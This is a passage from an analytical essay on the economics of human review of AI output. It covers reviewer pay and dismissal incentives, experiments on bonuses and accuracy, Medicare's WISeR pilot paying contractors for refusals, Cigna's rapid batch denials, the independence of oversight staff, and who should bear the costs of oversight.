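Yin and colleagues assume that pay cannot be negative. Without this assumption, the contracting paradox would largely disappear. With an AI error rate of 1%, the deployer could replace the $400 reward for each correct output with a $400 fine for each missed error. A reviewer with an effort of 0.8 misses an error in one draft out of 500, so the fines average $0.80 a draft. Base pay of $2.40 would cover the fines and the $1.60 cost of effort. But few people would accept a job that paid $2.40 a draft and fined them $400 for a missed error, and some could not pay.

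Dismissal can take the place of a fine. Suppose losing the job would cost the reviewer $20,000 in lower pay and time spent looking for work. A 2% chance of dismissal for each missed error is then equivalent to a $400 fine. If the deployer discovers only one in ten missed errors, each discovery must carry a 20% chance of dismissal to have the same effect. The threat is also weak when the job pays no better than the alternatives, as for a contractor who can find similar work the next day.

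*Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) describes a second problem that arises because pay cannot fall below zero. In its model, careful work always produces a good result, while minimal effort produces one with probability q. To make careful work worthwhile, the wage for a good result must be at least the extra cost of care divided by 1 − q. If q is 90%, careful work costs the worker $10 and minimal effort costs $6, the wage must be at least $40. If AI then reduces these costs to $9 and $4, both kinds of work become easier, but the difference between their costs grows from $4 to $5, so the required wage rises to $50.

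A firm in this position may prefer a badly paid job that demands little effort, even when careful work would create more value overall. Applying the model to oversight suggests that some deployers will knowingly settle for nominal review. The model's main assumption is that AI reduces the effort needed for passable work more than the effort needed for careful work. This assumption is based on studies of writing and customer support, and nobody has tested it on reviewers.

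All these models also assume that reviewers care only about money and effort. *Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002), a field experiment with call-centre staff, suggests that this is true of only some people. The experiment varied how closely an employer monitored its workers in their ordinary jobs. A significant fraction behaved roughly as the "rational cheater" theory predicts, but a substantial proportion did not respond to the changes. Whether employees responded was related to how they felt the employer treated them in general. If reviewers saw sentinels as a sign of distrust, a deployer could therefore lose some of the effort they would have given without being checked.

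Checking can also help without a bonus. In *Conspicuous Monitoring and Remote Work*, Jensen, Lyons and colleagues (2020) made the monitoring of remote workers in Kenya more visible, without changing the workers' pay contracts or the monitoring technology. The workers improved on parts of the job that their pay did not directly reward.

Professional duty can also sustain effort, but rare errors may weaken it in the same way that they weaken a bonus. In the worked example, a reviewer who receives no accuracy pay but values preventing an error at $40 reduces effort from 0.8 to 0.08 when the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, because a closer look is then much less likely to prevent an error. A radiologist who refuses on principle to sign an unread report behaves differently, because that commitment applies to every report. Deployers that rely on duty therefore depend on this kind of commitment,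 which reviewers can keep only if they have enough time for each case.

### Experiments on pay and accuracy

Experiments with paid volunteers have found that bonuses have little or no effect on accuracy. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2024; first posted in 2023), 307 people labelled 100 photographs of building entrances as accessible or inaccessible to wheelchair users. Everyone received £4.50, and some could earn another £3 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

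People with the bonus got 80.1% of the labels right, compared with 78.2% for those without it, and spent 27% longer on each image. Clear instructions made a much bigger difference to accuracy. People with detailed rules, for example on the height of a step, were 85.6% accurate, while those with only a general standard were 74.9% accurate. The group with both detailed rules and a bonus was the most accurate, at 86.7%.

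The bonus was also an expensive way to buy accuracy. Someone who is right 80% of the time would pass the ten-answer test about two times in three, so the bonus cost around £2 per person. It produced about two more correct labels per person, at about £1 each. However, the participants judged every photograph without AI suggestions, so they could not save effort by relying on a machine that is usually right.

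In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested a bonus on people who were checking AI suggestions. In this experiment, the same one in which extra work discouraged corrections, 2,784 participants each checked ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions, so they knew which were wrong. They told half of the participants that the most accurate 10% would receive £0.75 on top of the £1.95 fee, but the offer did not improve accuracy.

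The bonus may have been too small to test the theory. An average participant could expect to gain 7.5 pence, about 4% of the fee. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people were already doing their best and that the task was hard. Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules, and a bonus cannot give reviewers that understanding. Because of this gap, a deployer that plants only simple slips as sentinels will overestimate how many serious errors its reviewers catch.

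Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more for accuracy than the bonus did. Sceptics were more accurate than enthusiasts, mainly because they overlooked fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct suggestions.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, a study first posted in November 2025, argue that ordinary accuracy pay encourages people to accept AI answers even when their own would be better. Let γ be the reward for a correct answer, β the penalty for a wrong one and λ the cost of working out the answer. A person who would be right with probability P_H does best to accept the AI's answer whenever its probability of being right, P_AI, satisfies:

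P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

With a reward of 6 pence for being right, no penalty for being wrong and an effort cost of 1 penny, the effort is worthwhile only if it raises a reviewer's chance of being right by at least about 17 percentage points. Someone who would be right 80% of the time should then accept the answer of an AI that is right only 64% of the time.

To test a remedy, Holstein and colleagues asked 180 people to identify distorted images within five minutes. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or chose one themselves. A baseline group of 60 earned 6 pence per correct answer. A second group earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus another 3 pence if they had chosen it themselves. The last group earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus another 6 pence if they had chosen it themselves on an image where the AI's confidence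 was low.

| | Baseline | Bonus on every image | Bonus only at low AI confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly changed participants' behaviour but had little effect on their accuracy. When every image carried a bonus, some participants chose to answer for themselves and then entered the AI's answer, and several wrote that they did this to collect the money. The targeted bonus worked best where people had an advantage over the AI, raising accuracy on those images from 50% to 57%.

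Holstein and colleagues report that the differences in overall accuracy were statistically significant after they gave more weight to participants with more precise results. But each difference is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to distinguish from chance in a simple comparison between groups of 60. The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed gives roughly 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 in the baseline group, so a deployer with a long queue might prefer the baseline.

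These experiments suggest that money can change whether people engage with an AI's answer, but that better instructions or better-chosen reviewers may improve accuracy more. None of them tested a sentinel bonus on experienced staff over months of work.

### When checking benefits the institution but not the worker

Pay is one part of the difference between what a worker and an institution gain from checking AI output. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI without checking, or delegate it, check the result and redo the task if there is an error. The worker weighs the effort against what they personally gain from success and lose from failure. The institution has its own gains and losses from the outcome and bears only part of the burden of the worker's effort.

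In the paper's illustrative figures, completing a task successfully rather than failing is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. The institution's cost of effort is 30% of the worker's. The AI succeeds at 65% of tasks and the worker at 75%. Suppose redoing a task costs the worker 2.5 units. Finding an error is then worth 0.75 × 14 − 2.5 = 8 units to the worker and 0.75 × 26 − 0.3 × 2.5 = 18.75 to the institution.

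The worker skips a check that takes one unit of effort and finds a fifth of the AI's errors. The check finds an error in 7% of tasks, so it brings the worker 0.56 units, less than the effort it takes. For the institution, the same check is worth 1.31 units and costs 0.3. The institution therefore loses a check it would have wanted, even though the worker understands the AI perfectly well and has no automation bias.

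Behaviour in this model can change abruptly. The worker's gain changes linearly with the share of tasks delegated, so the worker does best by delegating either everything or nothing. A slight improvement in the AI can move a worker from doing every task by hand to delegating all of them unchecked. If that worker is poor at spotting errors, the quality of the work falls even though the AI has improved. Better checking skills can also lower quality at first, if they lead a worker to start delegating before those skills are good enough to make it safe. Huang and colleagues find that the switch becomes gradual if the drawbacks of delegating grow with the share delegated, but the general pattern remains.

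In the model, paying workers to check works better than raising the reward for success. A uniform increase in that reward helps with some workers but not others. Paying for checking leads more workers to check and narrows the range of cases in which AI lowers quality. But the institution has to be able to observe whether workers check, and time spent is a poor measure of that.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with data on one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases both with and without AI. They counted a reading as successful only if it matched expert opinion on all 14 possible findings. The clinician succeeded in 17 cases without AI and 15 with it, and the AI alone succeeded in 14. A difference of two cases could easily be due to chance, and the exercise shows how to fit the model to data but doesn't test the model's predictions. The clinician took 173 seconds a case without AI and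 117 with it. According to the model, about 107 of those 117 seconds went on checking, which caught only 9% of the AI's errors.

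## When the reviewer's employer gains from the verdict

A reviewer on a fixed salary earns the same whatever the verdict, but the employer may earn more from one verdict than from another. If a reviewer at the hypothetical lender blocks a $20,000 loan that the AI wanted to approve, the lending desk loses about $1,000 a year in interest. The head of lending may also decide how many reviewers the bank keeps.

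### Independence as a matter of money

Reviewers' financial independence depends on who sets the oversight budget, who can cut it, and who gains from one verdict over another. If the head of lending controls the budget and also has a sales target, the bank can get more approvals without changing anyone's salary or telling a reviewer to pass a bad loan. It can, for example, raise the daily quota, promote reviewers who rarely object, or leave a vacancy unfilled.

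Rules about reviewers' own pay don't remove these pressures. US regulations on employer health plans, for example, forbid basing a claims reviewer's hiring, pay or promotion on how likely they are to support refusals. An insurer that obeys this rule still saves money on every claim it refuses and still decides how much time a reviewer has for each claim.

An employer can gain from either approval or refusal. A lending desk gains from approvals until the borrowers default, while an insurer gains from refusals. Auditors whose clients pay them, and reviewers who depend on an AI developer's money, face related conflicts.

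### WISeR's payment for refusals

The employer's gain is usually hard to measure, but a US government pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) has a published formula for it. Medicare, the public health insurance for Americans who are over 65 or disabled, used to let doctors provide most treatments without prior approval. Since January 2026, for more than a dozen procedures, such as epidural injections for back pain, doctors in six states have had to either request approval first or have their bills reviewed before Medicare pays.

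The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, assigned one technology company to each state. The companies use AI to help compare requests with Medicare's existing rules, and a licensed clinician must review every refusal. CMS chose procedures it considers prone to waste or fraud, including the use of skin substitutes on chronic wounds. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, found that Medicare's spending on these products rose from $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024.

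CMS pays the companies a share of the money that Medicare saves when they refuse a request. According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the payment for a refusal that stands is:

B × (1 − d) × 0.25 × m

B is the regional benchmark, the average Medicare recently paid for a visit involving that procedure in that area, excluding the patient's share. The discount d is the proportion of claims for the procedure that Medicare's ordinary contractors refused as medically unnecessary in 2025. CMS subtracts it because those savings would have happened without the pilot. The quality multiplier m is 100% for companies that earn at least 85% of the available quality points, 95% for those that earn 60% to 84%, and 90% for the rest.

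Take a request for an implanted nerve stimulator. KFF puts the average Medicare payment for stimulator services at $17,200 in 2024, which can stand in for the regional benchmark. If the discount is 10%, a company with a top quality score earns this much from a refusal:

$17,200 × 0.90 × 0.25 × 1.00 = $3,870

It would earn $3,676.50 with a score in the middle band and $3,483 with the lowest score. It earns nothing if it approves the request. When a doctor has already treated the patient and sent the bill, CMS uses the amount saved on that bill instead of the benchmark, and the rest of the formula is the same.

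The clinicians who check the AI's proposed refusals therefore reduce their company's income each time they overrule one. A 20-minute review costs $95 at $4.74 a minute, the price Kim and colleagues put on a radiologist's time. The company makes $3,775 after paying for the review if the clinician confirms the refusal of the stimulator, and loses $95 if the clinician approves the request.

The incentive is different for cheap procedures. With the same discount, refusing a procedure with a benchmark of $300 would earn the company only $67.50. A careful 20-minute review would cost more than that. The company could profit only if the clinician took less than about 14 minutes, so it could avoid a loss by approving cheap requests automatically or by hurrying its clinicians.

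### The objection and CMS's reply

Physician groups and members of Congress object that the formula rewards companies for refusing care. CMS's actuary apparently shared this concern. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the pilot, quotes the actuary's warning that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

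The critics have financial interests too. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, so a doctor who performs the procedure gains from an approval, just as the company gains from a refusal. Yaver (2026) acknowledges in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, an article otherwise hostile to WISeR, that paying this way can encourage unnecessary treatment.

CMS answers that the payment rules discourage wrongful refusals. According to its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS requires a clinician's review, audits decisions, reduces payments for inaccuracy or lateness, and takes back the payment when a doctor or patient wins an appeal. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician. CMS argues that the company has a reason to get the first decision right, because it receives at most one payment per patient and procedure and bears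 the cost of handling every resubmission.

The quality adjustment is weak. The lowest score cuts a company's payments by 10%, which the company could make up with just over 11% more refusals that stand. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that obtained about 1,000 pages of CMS records through a lawsuit, also criticises the cut as too small.

Taking back payments is a limited deterrent too, because the company loses only the money that the refusal brought in. If doctors and patients overturn 20% of a company's wrongful refusals of stimulators, each wrongful refusal still earns an average of $3,096, before the cost of reviews. To remove that gain, CMS would have to take back the payment and also charge a fine of $15,480 for each refusal overturned. The rule on resubmissions adds some cost, but another 20-minute review at $95 is small compared with the $3,870 payment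 for a refusal. That cost matters much more for the $300 procedure.

CMS's strongest sanctions lie outside the formula. It can order a company to produce a corrective plan, withhold its payments, or remove it from a pilot due to run until the end of 2031. A company removed for wrongful refusals could lose years of income. How well this deters companies depends on how good the audits are at detecting such refusals and whether CMS is willing to act on them.

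Another safeguard may work against the company's interest. Doctors who submit at least ten requests and have at least 90% approved can qualify for an exemption from review for at least a year. This spares careful doctors a lot of paperwork. But the company cannot earn anything from an exempt doctor's requests, so it has a reason to keep approval rates below 90%. CMS lets companies set a lower threshold but not a higher one.

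### Refusals, reversals and delays

Early refusal rates were high in some states. EFF reports that two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix Health in Washington state, refused more than it approved. In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% were approved after a physician's review, according to *Washington Post* figures cited in Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Approval rates in Medicare's privately run plans often exceed 90%, but those plans review a different mix of treatments.

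In Texas, 38 of every 100 requests were not approved at first. The figures suggest that physicians' review reversed 22 of those 38 decisions, or about 58%. Physicians who just confirmed whatever earned the company money would have reversed far fewer. The figures don't show how many of the other 16 requests met Medicare's rules, and they cover a short period in one state.

Delays are better documented. CMS's target is three days, but EFF found one request in the released records that had gone unanswered for 83 days. Hanson's November 2026 *Newsweek* article, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter from Genzeon, some for up to 23 days. In Arizona, Zyter had sent no decision letters. Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer,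 missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal, and CMS threatened to withhold payment.

In April, the Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals. They reported that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks, and that they had added staff to handle the paperwork. Part of the cost of checking has therefore moved from Medicare to hospitals.

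Genzeon and Zyter blamed most of the trouble on a rushed start. Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes, while Zyter said its technical faults had not affected clinical review. The payment formula supports part of this explanation, because a late decision earns a company nothing extra and can lower its quality score. Innovaccer even told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready, which meant giving up any income from refusals. But a company that earns nothing from approvals has little reason to hire more people to issue them quickly.

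CMS's letters mostly concern missed deadlines and missing documents, which are easy to detect from outside. The letter to Virtix also mentioned "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following the programme's guidance. To establish that a refusal was wrong, CMS needs a clinician to reread the file.

WISeR has probably reduced treatment. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports a study in which Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. From January to June 2026, monthly visits for epidural injections fell by 15.0% relative to the earlier level, and visits for the other targeted procedures fell by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in services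 that did not yet need approval, which makes it more likely that the new requirement caused the decline. Neprash said the study did not yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

### Why the data cannot isolate the incentive

None of these figures shows how much the companies' pay affected their decisions. CMS pays all six companies by the same formula, so there is no flat-fee group to compare them with. Neprash and Barnett's comparison states had neither the approval requirement nor the payment for refusals. The decline in treatment could therefore come from the paperwork alone, which may discourage doctors from requesting approval.

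A high refusal rate could reflect greed, but also incomplete forms, unfamiliar rules or many unjustified requests. Reversals are ambiguous too. A doctor may win approval by resubmitting the request with a missing scan added, even though the first refusal was correct. And if a patient gives up after a wrongful refusal, the statistics count that refusal as a success.

CMS could learn more by having independent clinicians review a random sample of approvals and refusals without knowing the original decisions. If a company wrongly refused many requests but wrongly approved few, that would suggest a bias towards refusal, though the AI or a cautious reading of the rules could also cause that bias. To isolate the effect of pay, CMS would have to vary it, for example by paying a fixed fee for some randomly chosen requests and a share of savings for others, and compare the errors. The company's staff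 would have to know which kind of payment applied, or at least work under managers who did.

### WISeR's political status

The pilot was still running in early December 2026, but its future was uncertain. In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before it took effect. Democrats used that finding to force a vote on a resolution to repeal it, and in July the Senate voted 46–50 along party lines against taking up the resolution.

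The Republican-led House Appropriations Committee voted in June for a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR. That bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot in place. Hanson notes that the temporary law expires on 11 December and that Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January, so opponents may soon have another chance to cut off the money. CMS has said it may add more companies, regions and procedures in later years.

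### Cigna's doctors and the pressure for speed

Unlike WISeR's companies, which earn money from the verdict, most organisations earn nothing from review, and their managers can reduce its cost by giving reviewers less time. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer system called PXDX compared the diagnosis with the treatment and flagged mismatches, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors did not open the patients' files.

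At that speed, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. At the same $4.74 a minute, the doctors' time would cost about $28,000, or less than ten cents per refusal. Five minutes on each claim would take 25,000 hours and cost about $7.1 million. A company that treats medical review as an expense can save a great deal by making that review a formality, even if it pays its doctors a fixed salary and doesn't reward refusals.

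Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PXDX was a simple sorting tool that did not use AI and helped to pay doctors faster for routine procedures. It also said that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. Refusing to pay after treatment is importantly different from refusing in advance, but it may still leave the patient with a bill.

Cigna's case involves more than pressure for speed, because an insurer also saves money when it refuses a claim under a policy whose costs it bears. Saving on wages and saving on claims are motives that call for different remedies. More time per case would help a reviewer whose employer only wants to save on wages, but an employer that also profits from refusals may use the extra time to look for better grounds to refuse.

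### Reporting lines, budgets and protection from dismissal

A deployer can protect its oversight staff from the unit whose work they check. At the lender, reviewers could report to the chief risk officer, with direct access to the board, instead of to the head of lending. The board could set the $30,000 monthly budget for a year at a time and require a written reason for any cut. The lending desk could not then reduce the review rate in a month when it was short of its target. Dismissing a reviewer could require approval from someone outside the desk, so that a reviewer who often blocked loans would not depend on the people who wanted to make them to keep the job.

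The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives data protection officers several of these protections. Public bodies and many companies that handle personal data on a large scale must appoint an officer, who advises them and checks whether they comply. Article 38 of the GDPR requires the organisation to give the officer the necessary resources and bars it from telling the officer how to do the job. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management, and the organisation may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job. Article 26 of the AI Act gives human overseers no comparable protection from dismissal.

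Article 38 doesn't define how much money is "necessary" or stop management from making a general budget cut that includes the officer's team. An employer can also dismiss an officer for reasons unrelated to the role, such as a reorganisation, and the real motive may be hard to prove. Germany goes further by allowing dismissal only for a serious cause, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that member states may add such protection as long as it does not undermine the GDPR's aims.

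Independence can also fail when one person holds two jobs. The GDPR allows data protection officers to have other duties only if these create no conflict of interest. In 2020, the Belgian data protection authority fined a company €50,000 because its officer also headed the compliance, risk management and audit departments, and so had to check their decisions. A deployer creates the same problem when it makes the manager of an AI project responsible for overseeing the AI.

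The US Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, updated in 2024, gives prosecutors questions rather than fixed requirements for deciding how to treat a company suspected of a crime. They ask whether compliance staff have direct access to the board, who decides their pay and promotion, and whether the company has turned down their requests for resources, and why. Under the 2024 version, prosecutors also ask how the company's spending on compliance technology compares with its other technology spending, and how people oversee its use of AI. Good answers can reduce the penalty, but a company that doesn't expect an investigation has little to gain from preparing answers.

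### Evidence on whether the protections work

The largest survey of data protection officers suggests that formal protection does more to shield them from instructions than to secure them enough resources. Twenty-five European authorities gathered more than 17,000 replies from organisations and their officers in 2023, and the European Data Protection Board published the results in January 2024. Most officers said they received no instructions on how to do their job. But the authorities found officers with too few resources, conflicting duties or no regular access to top management, more than five years after Article 38 took effect. The replies were largely self-reported, and the survey did not compare officers who had these protections with similar staff who lacked them.

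In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored large US bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management, based on signs such as the chief risk officer's rank and pay relative to the chief executive's. Banks with higher scores before the 2007–2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and a lower risk of extreme losses. Cautious banks may both promote their risk officers and make safer loans, so the scores may partly measure a bank's general attitude to risk. The officers also oversaw whole portfolios, whereas reviewers of individual AI outputs have much less influence.

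A separate reporting line can shield staff from an operating unit, but the board above them still answers for the whole company's income. A WISeR clinician who reported to the board would still work for a company that the pilot pays only for refusals. CMS would have to change the payment to remove that conflict. It already pays Medicare's regular regional contractors for the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide. This gives them no reason to favour refusals, but CMS still has to check that they read the files.

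## Who ought to bear the cost

CMS can pay Medicare's regular contractors for their reviews because taxes and premiums fund the programme. A hospital that buys an AI tool has no such funding, and several views about who should pay for overseeing the tool are defensible.

Suppose a small hospital licenses a tool that looks for signs of lung cancer in 10,000 chest X-rays a year. Reviewing its output, monitoring it and auditing it annually costs $100,000. The developer knows the model and can repair a fault for every customer at once. The hospital knows its patients and decides how many radiologists are on duty. Patients and their insurers share the benefit of earlier diagnosis. When the tool misses a cancer, the public pays for part of the harm through disability benefits and more expensive treatment.

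### Four principles applied to the hospital

One view is that whoever benefits should pay, because it is unfair to enjoy the gains and leave the costs to others. Suppose the tool is worth $400,000 a year: $200,000 to patients in better health, $100,000 to insurers in cheaper treatment, $60,000 to the hospital in saved time and $40,000 to the developer in profit. If they divide the $100,000 oversight bill in the same proportions, patients owe $50,000, insurers $25,000, the hospital $15,000 and the developer $10,000.

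In practice, nobody could work out these sums with much confidence. *Compensation Duties* (Mintz-Woo, 2023) surveys the similar debate about who should pay for climate change. The profits from emissions reach shareholders and employees, then the shops where they spend their money, until almost everyone has benefited a little. At the hospital, nobody can say which patients with an early diagnosis would have received one from a radiologist anyway. Benefit is also a poor guide to what people can afford. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* points out that someone may benefit from emissions and still be very poor. Similarly, a patient may gain years of life from an early diagnosis but be too ill to work.

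Others hold that whoever creates a risk should pay to control it, since people are responsible for what their choices do to others. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, introduced this "polluter pays" principle in 1974. But responsibility usually requires knowledge, and Mintz-Woo reports the objection that early polluters could not have known about the harm. A developer could say the same of a fault that no reasonable test would have revealed.

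A more serious difficulty for AI is that several parties often create the risk together. Suppose the tool misses tumours in images from older X-ray machines. The developer trained it on images from newer machines, and the hospital connected it to an old one. Neither decision alone would have caused the misses. The economist Ronald Coase discussed a similar dispute in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). A man built a high wall beside his neighbour's chimneys, and smoke filled the neighbour's house. The appeal judges blamed the neighbour for lighting the fires, but Coase argued that both men had caused the nuisance, because it would not have happened without the wall. If the developer and the hospital both cause the misses, they need a rule other than causation to divide the bill.

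The legal scholar Guido Calabresi wanted strict liability to fall on the party that could prevent the harm most cheaply, according to Pardolesi and Tassone in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*. Under strict liability, that party pays for the harm without anyone having to prove fault. He aimed to minimise the sum of three costs: the cost of accidents and of avoiding them, the cost of spreading the losses, and the cost of administration.

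Suppose the developer can correct the model's fault with older machines for $200,000. Each affected hospital could instead have a radiologist recheck the images, at a cost of $15,000 over the life of its contract. If 500 hospitals have older machines, rechecking would cost them $7.5 million, so the developer should correct the model. If only 13 do, rechecking would be slightly cheaper. Only the hospital can reduce some other risks. For example, changing the model cannot give a hospital the extra radiologists it needs to check urgent results at night.

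Calabresi's approach requires somebody to know what prevention would cost each party, and each has a reason to exaggerate its own cost. The approach also works best when one party's precaution makes the other's unnecessary, which is not the case when the developer has to announce a fault and the hospital has to act on the warning. Nor is it always fair to charge someone because they could have prevented the harm cheaply. A patient might be able to prevent a missed diagnosis most cheaply by asking for a second opinion, but few people would conclude that patients should pay for the tool's errors.

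The cost could fall on whoever can best afford it, because the same sum is a smaller sacrifice for a rich organisation than for a poor one. Taxpayers, a large insurer or a large developer might pay for oversight at a small hospital, although a start-up developer may have less money than the hospital. Mintz-Woo reports the objection that being able to pay does not by itself create a duty to pay. Even if the rich have a duty to help, they might do more good by spending the money on something else, such as vaccinations.

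Charging by wealth can also discourage good behaviour. *Introducing Climate Ethics* (2021), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, warns of perverse incentives when people become better able to pay by doing something valuable. A hospital that had saved money through good management would owe more than one that had wasted it, and neither hospital's bill would depend on how safely it used AI.

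| Who should pay | Fault with older X-ray machines | Too few radiologists at night |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever benefits | Patients, insurers, hospital and developer, in proportion to their gains | The same |
| Whoever creates the risk | Developer and hospital together | Hospital |
| Whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply | Developer, if at least 14 hospitals have the problem | Hospital |
| Whoever can best afford it | Taxpayers, a large insurer or a large developer | The same |

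The disagreement is sharpest over night staffing. The hospital creates the risk by how it staffs its nights, and only the hospital can remove it, but it may also be the least able to pay. A government could leave the hospital responsible for its mistakes and give it a fixed grant for oversight of, say, $40,000 a year. Because the grant does not rise when the hospital makes more mistakes, the hospital still gains from preventing them. A promise to cover whatever the mistakes cost would remove that gain. The government would still have to check that the hospital spent the grant on oversight.

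### Who ends up paying

The party that receives the bill may not be the one that ends up poorer, because it can change its prices or buy less. Economists call the final distribution of the burden the incidence of a charge. It depends on elasticity, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought or sold changes when the price changes by 1%. The less a party can adjust, the more of the charge it bears. EconPort, an economics teaching website, gives the buyers' share as:

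supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

If the supply elasticity is 3 and the demand elasticity is 1, deployers bear 3/4, or 75 cents, of a $1 charge.

Suppose developers sell AI readings of X-rays for $10 each, with a demand elasticity of 1 and a supply elasticity of 3. If the government charges developers $1 per reading to fund oversight, the price rises to $10.75 and developers keep $9.75. Deployers pay 7.5% more and buy 7.5% fewer readings. Developers receive 2.5% less and supply 7.5% fewer, so supply still matches demand. If the government collects the dollar from deployers instead, the developers' price falls to $9.75, and deployers still pay $10.75 in total.

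These elasticities are invented, and a hospital that has built its work around one tool may have little room to adjust. Natarajan and colleagues warn that technical and contractual switching costs can tie a hospital to one vendor even when a better or cheaper product is available. If the demand elasticity were 0.2, hospitals would bear about 94 cents of the dollar. The net burden is smaller if hospitals value the checks that the dollar pays for. If they value them at 60 cents, the net burden is 40 cents, and with the original elasticities hospitals would bear 30 cents of that and developers 10.

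A long contract can make it matter whether the developer or the hospital owes the charge. Under a three-year licence at a fixed price, whichever one owes it bears the full amount until renewal, because the price cannot change before then. The exception is a contract with a clause that passes new charges on to the other side.

The 75-cent result assumes that developers compete. A developer with no close rivals can set its own price, which changes the split. Suppose each reading costs it the same to produce. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, its profit is highest when it passes on 50 cents of the dollar. If demand has a constant elasticity of 3, its profit is highest when it raises the price by $1.50, more than the charge.

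Whether reimbursement is fixed affects who ends up paying the hospital's share. A hospital that negotiates its own prices may recover some of the 75 cents from insurers, which may then raise premiums. If a public programme pays a fixed amount for each X-ray, the hospital has to find the money elsewhere. It might leave a nursing post vacant, in which case part of the burden falls on patients, though they are not billed. The hospital might also offer the developer something other than money. Natarajan and colleagues point out that some access agreements give vendors commercial rights to clinical data, so a low bill can leave out part of what a hospital gives in return.

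### Coase's argument about bargaining

Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, people would reach the efficient result whoever the law held responsible. In one of his examples, a confectioner's machinery disturbed the doctor next door, and a court gave the doctor the right to stop it. If the machinery was worth more to the confectioner than quiet was to the doctor, the confectioner could still buy the doctor's permission to run it. Had the court ruled the other way, a doctor who valued quiet more could have paid the confectioner to stop.

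Suppose a warning feature would cost the AI developer $4,000 and prevent errors that cost $10,000. If the developer is liable for the errors, it adds the feature and saves $6,000. If the hospital bears the losses, it can pay the developer between $4,000 and $10,000 to add it. The law affects who ends up richer, but the developer adds the feature either way.

George Stigler, a colleague of Coase, gave the Coase theorem its name in 1966, according to *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020). Coase himself had not set out to propose a theorem. In Medema's version, rational people who can bargain at no cost will use resources efficiently however the law first distributes the rights. The stronger claim that they will use resources in the same way under every distribution needs further conditions, including that wealth does not limit what people can offer for the things they value. This condition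 fails if, for example, a poor patient badly wants a second reading of an X-ray but can't pay for it.

Coase called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find the other parties, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. That is especially hard with AI errors, because most of the people at risk have no part in the contract between the hospital and the developer. Suppose better checking would cost $20,000 and spare 10,000 patients an average of $5 of harm each, or $50,000 altogether. The patients would gain by paying for it together, but if it cost even $10 to reach each patient and agree terms, the bargaining alone would cost $100,000. Many patients also do not know that the hospital uses AI, and each patient would do best if the others paid.

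Errors are also hard to trace. The doctor could hear the confectioner's machines, but a patient who receives a late diagnosis cannot tell whether the tool missed the tumour, the radiologist overlooked it, or it was too small to see. The hospital and the developer may struggle too, because the hospital holds the patient's records and the developer holds the details of the model.

Hospitals have trouble bargaining even over a fault everyone can see. Correcting the problem with older machines costs $200,000 and would save 500 hospitals $7.5 million in total, but only $15,000 each. A small hospital would never pay for the correction alone, and it may wait for the others to pay. Coase thought government regulation could help where harm affects many people and bargaining is expensive, although he warned that regulators are costly and fallible too.

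### Liability or a duty to employ overseers

A government can make the responsible party compensate victims or employ overseers. That party pays compensation only after harm has occurred, but it pays overseers even if nothing goes wrong.

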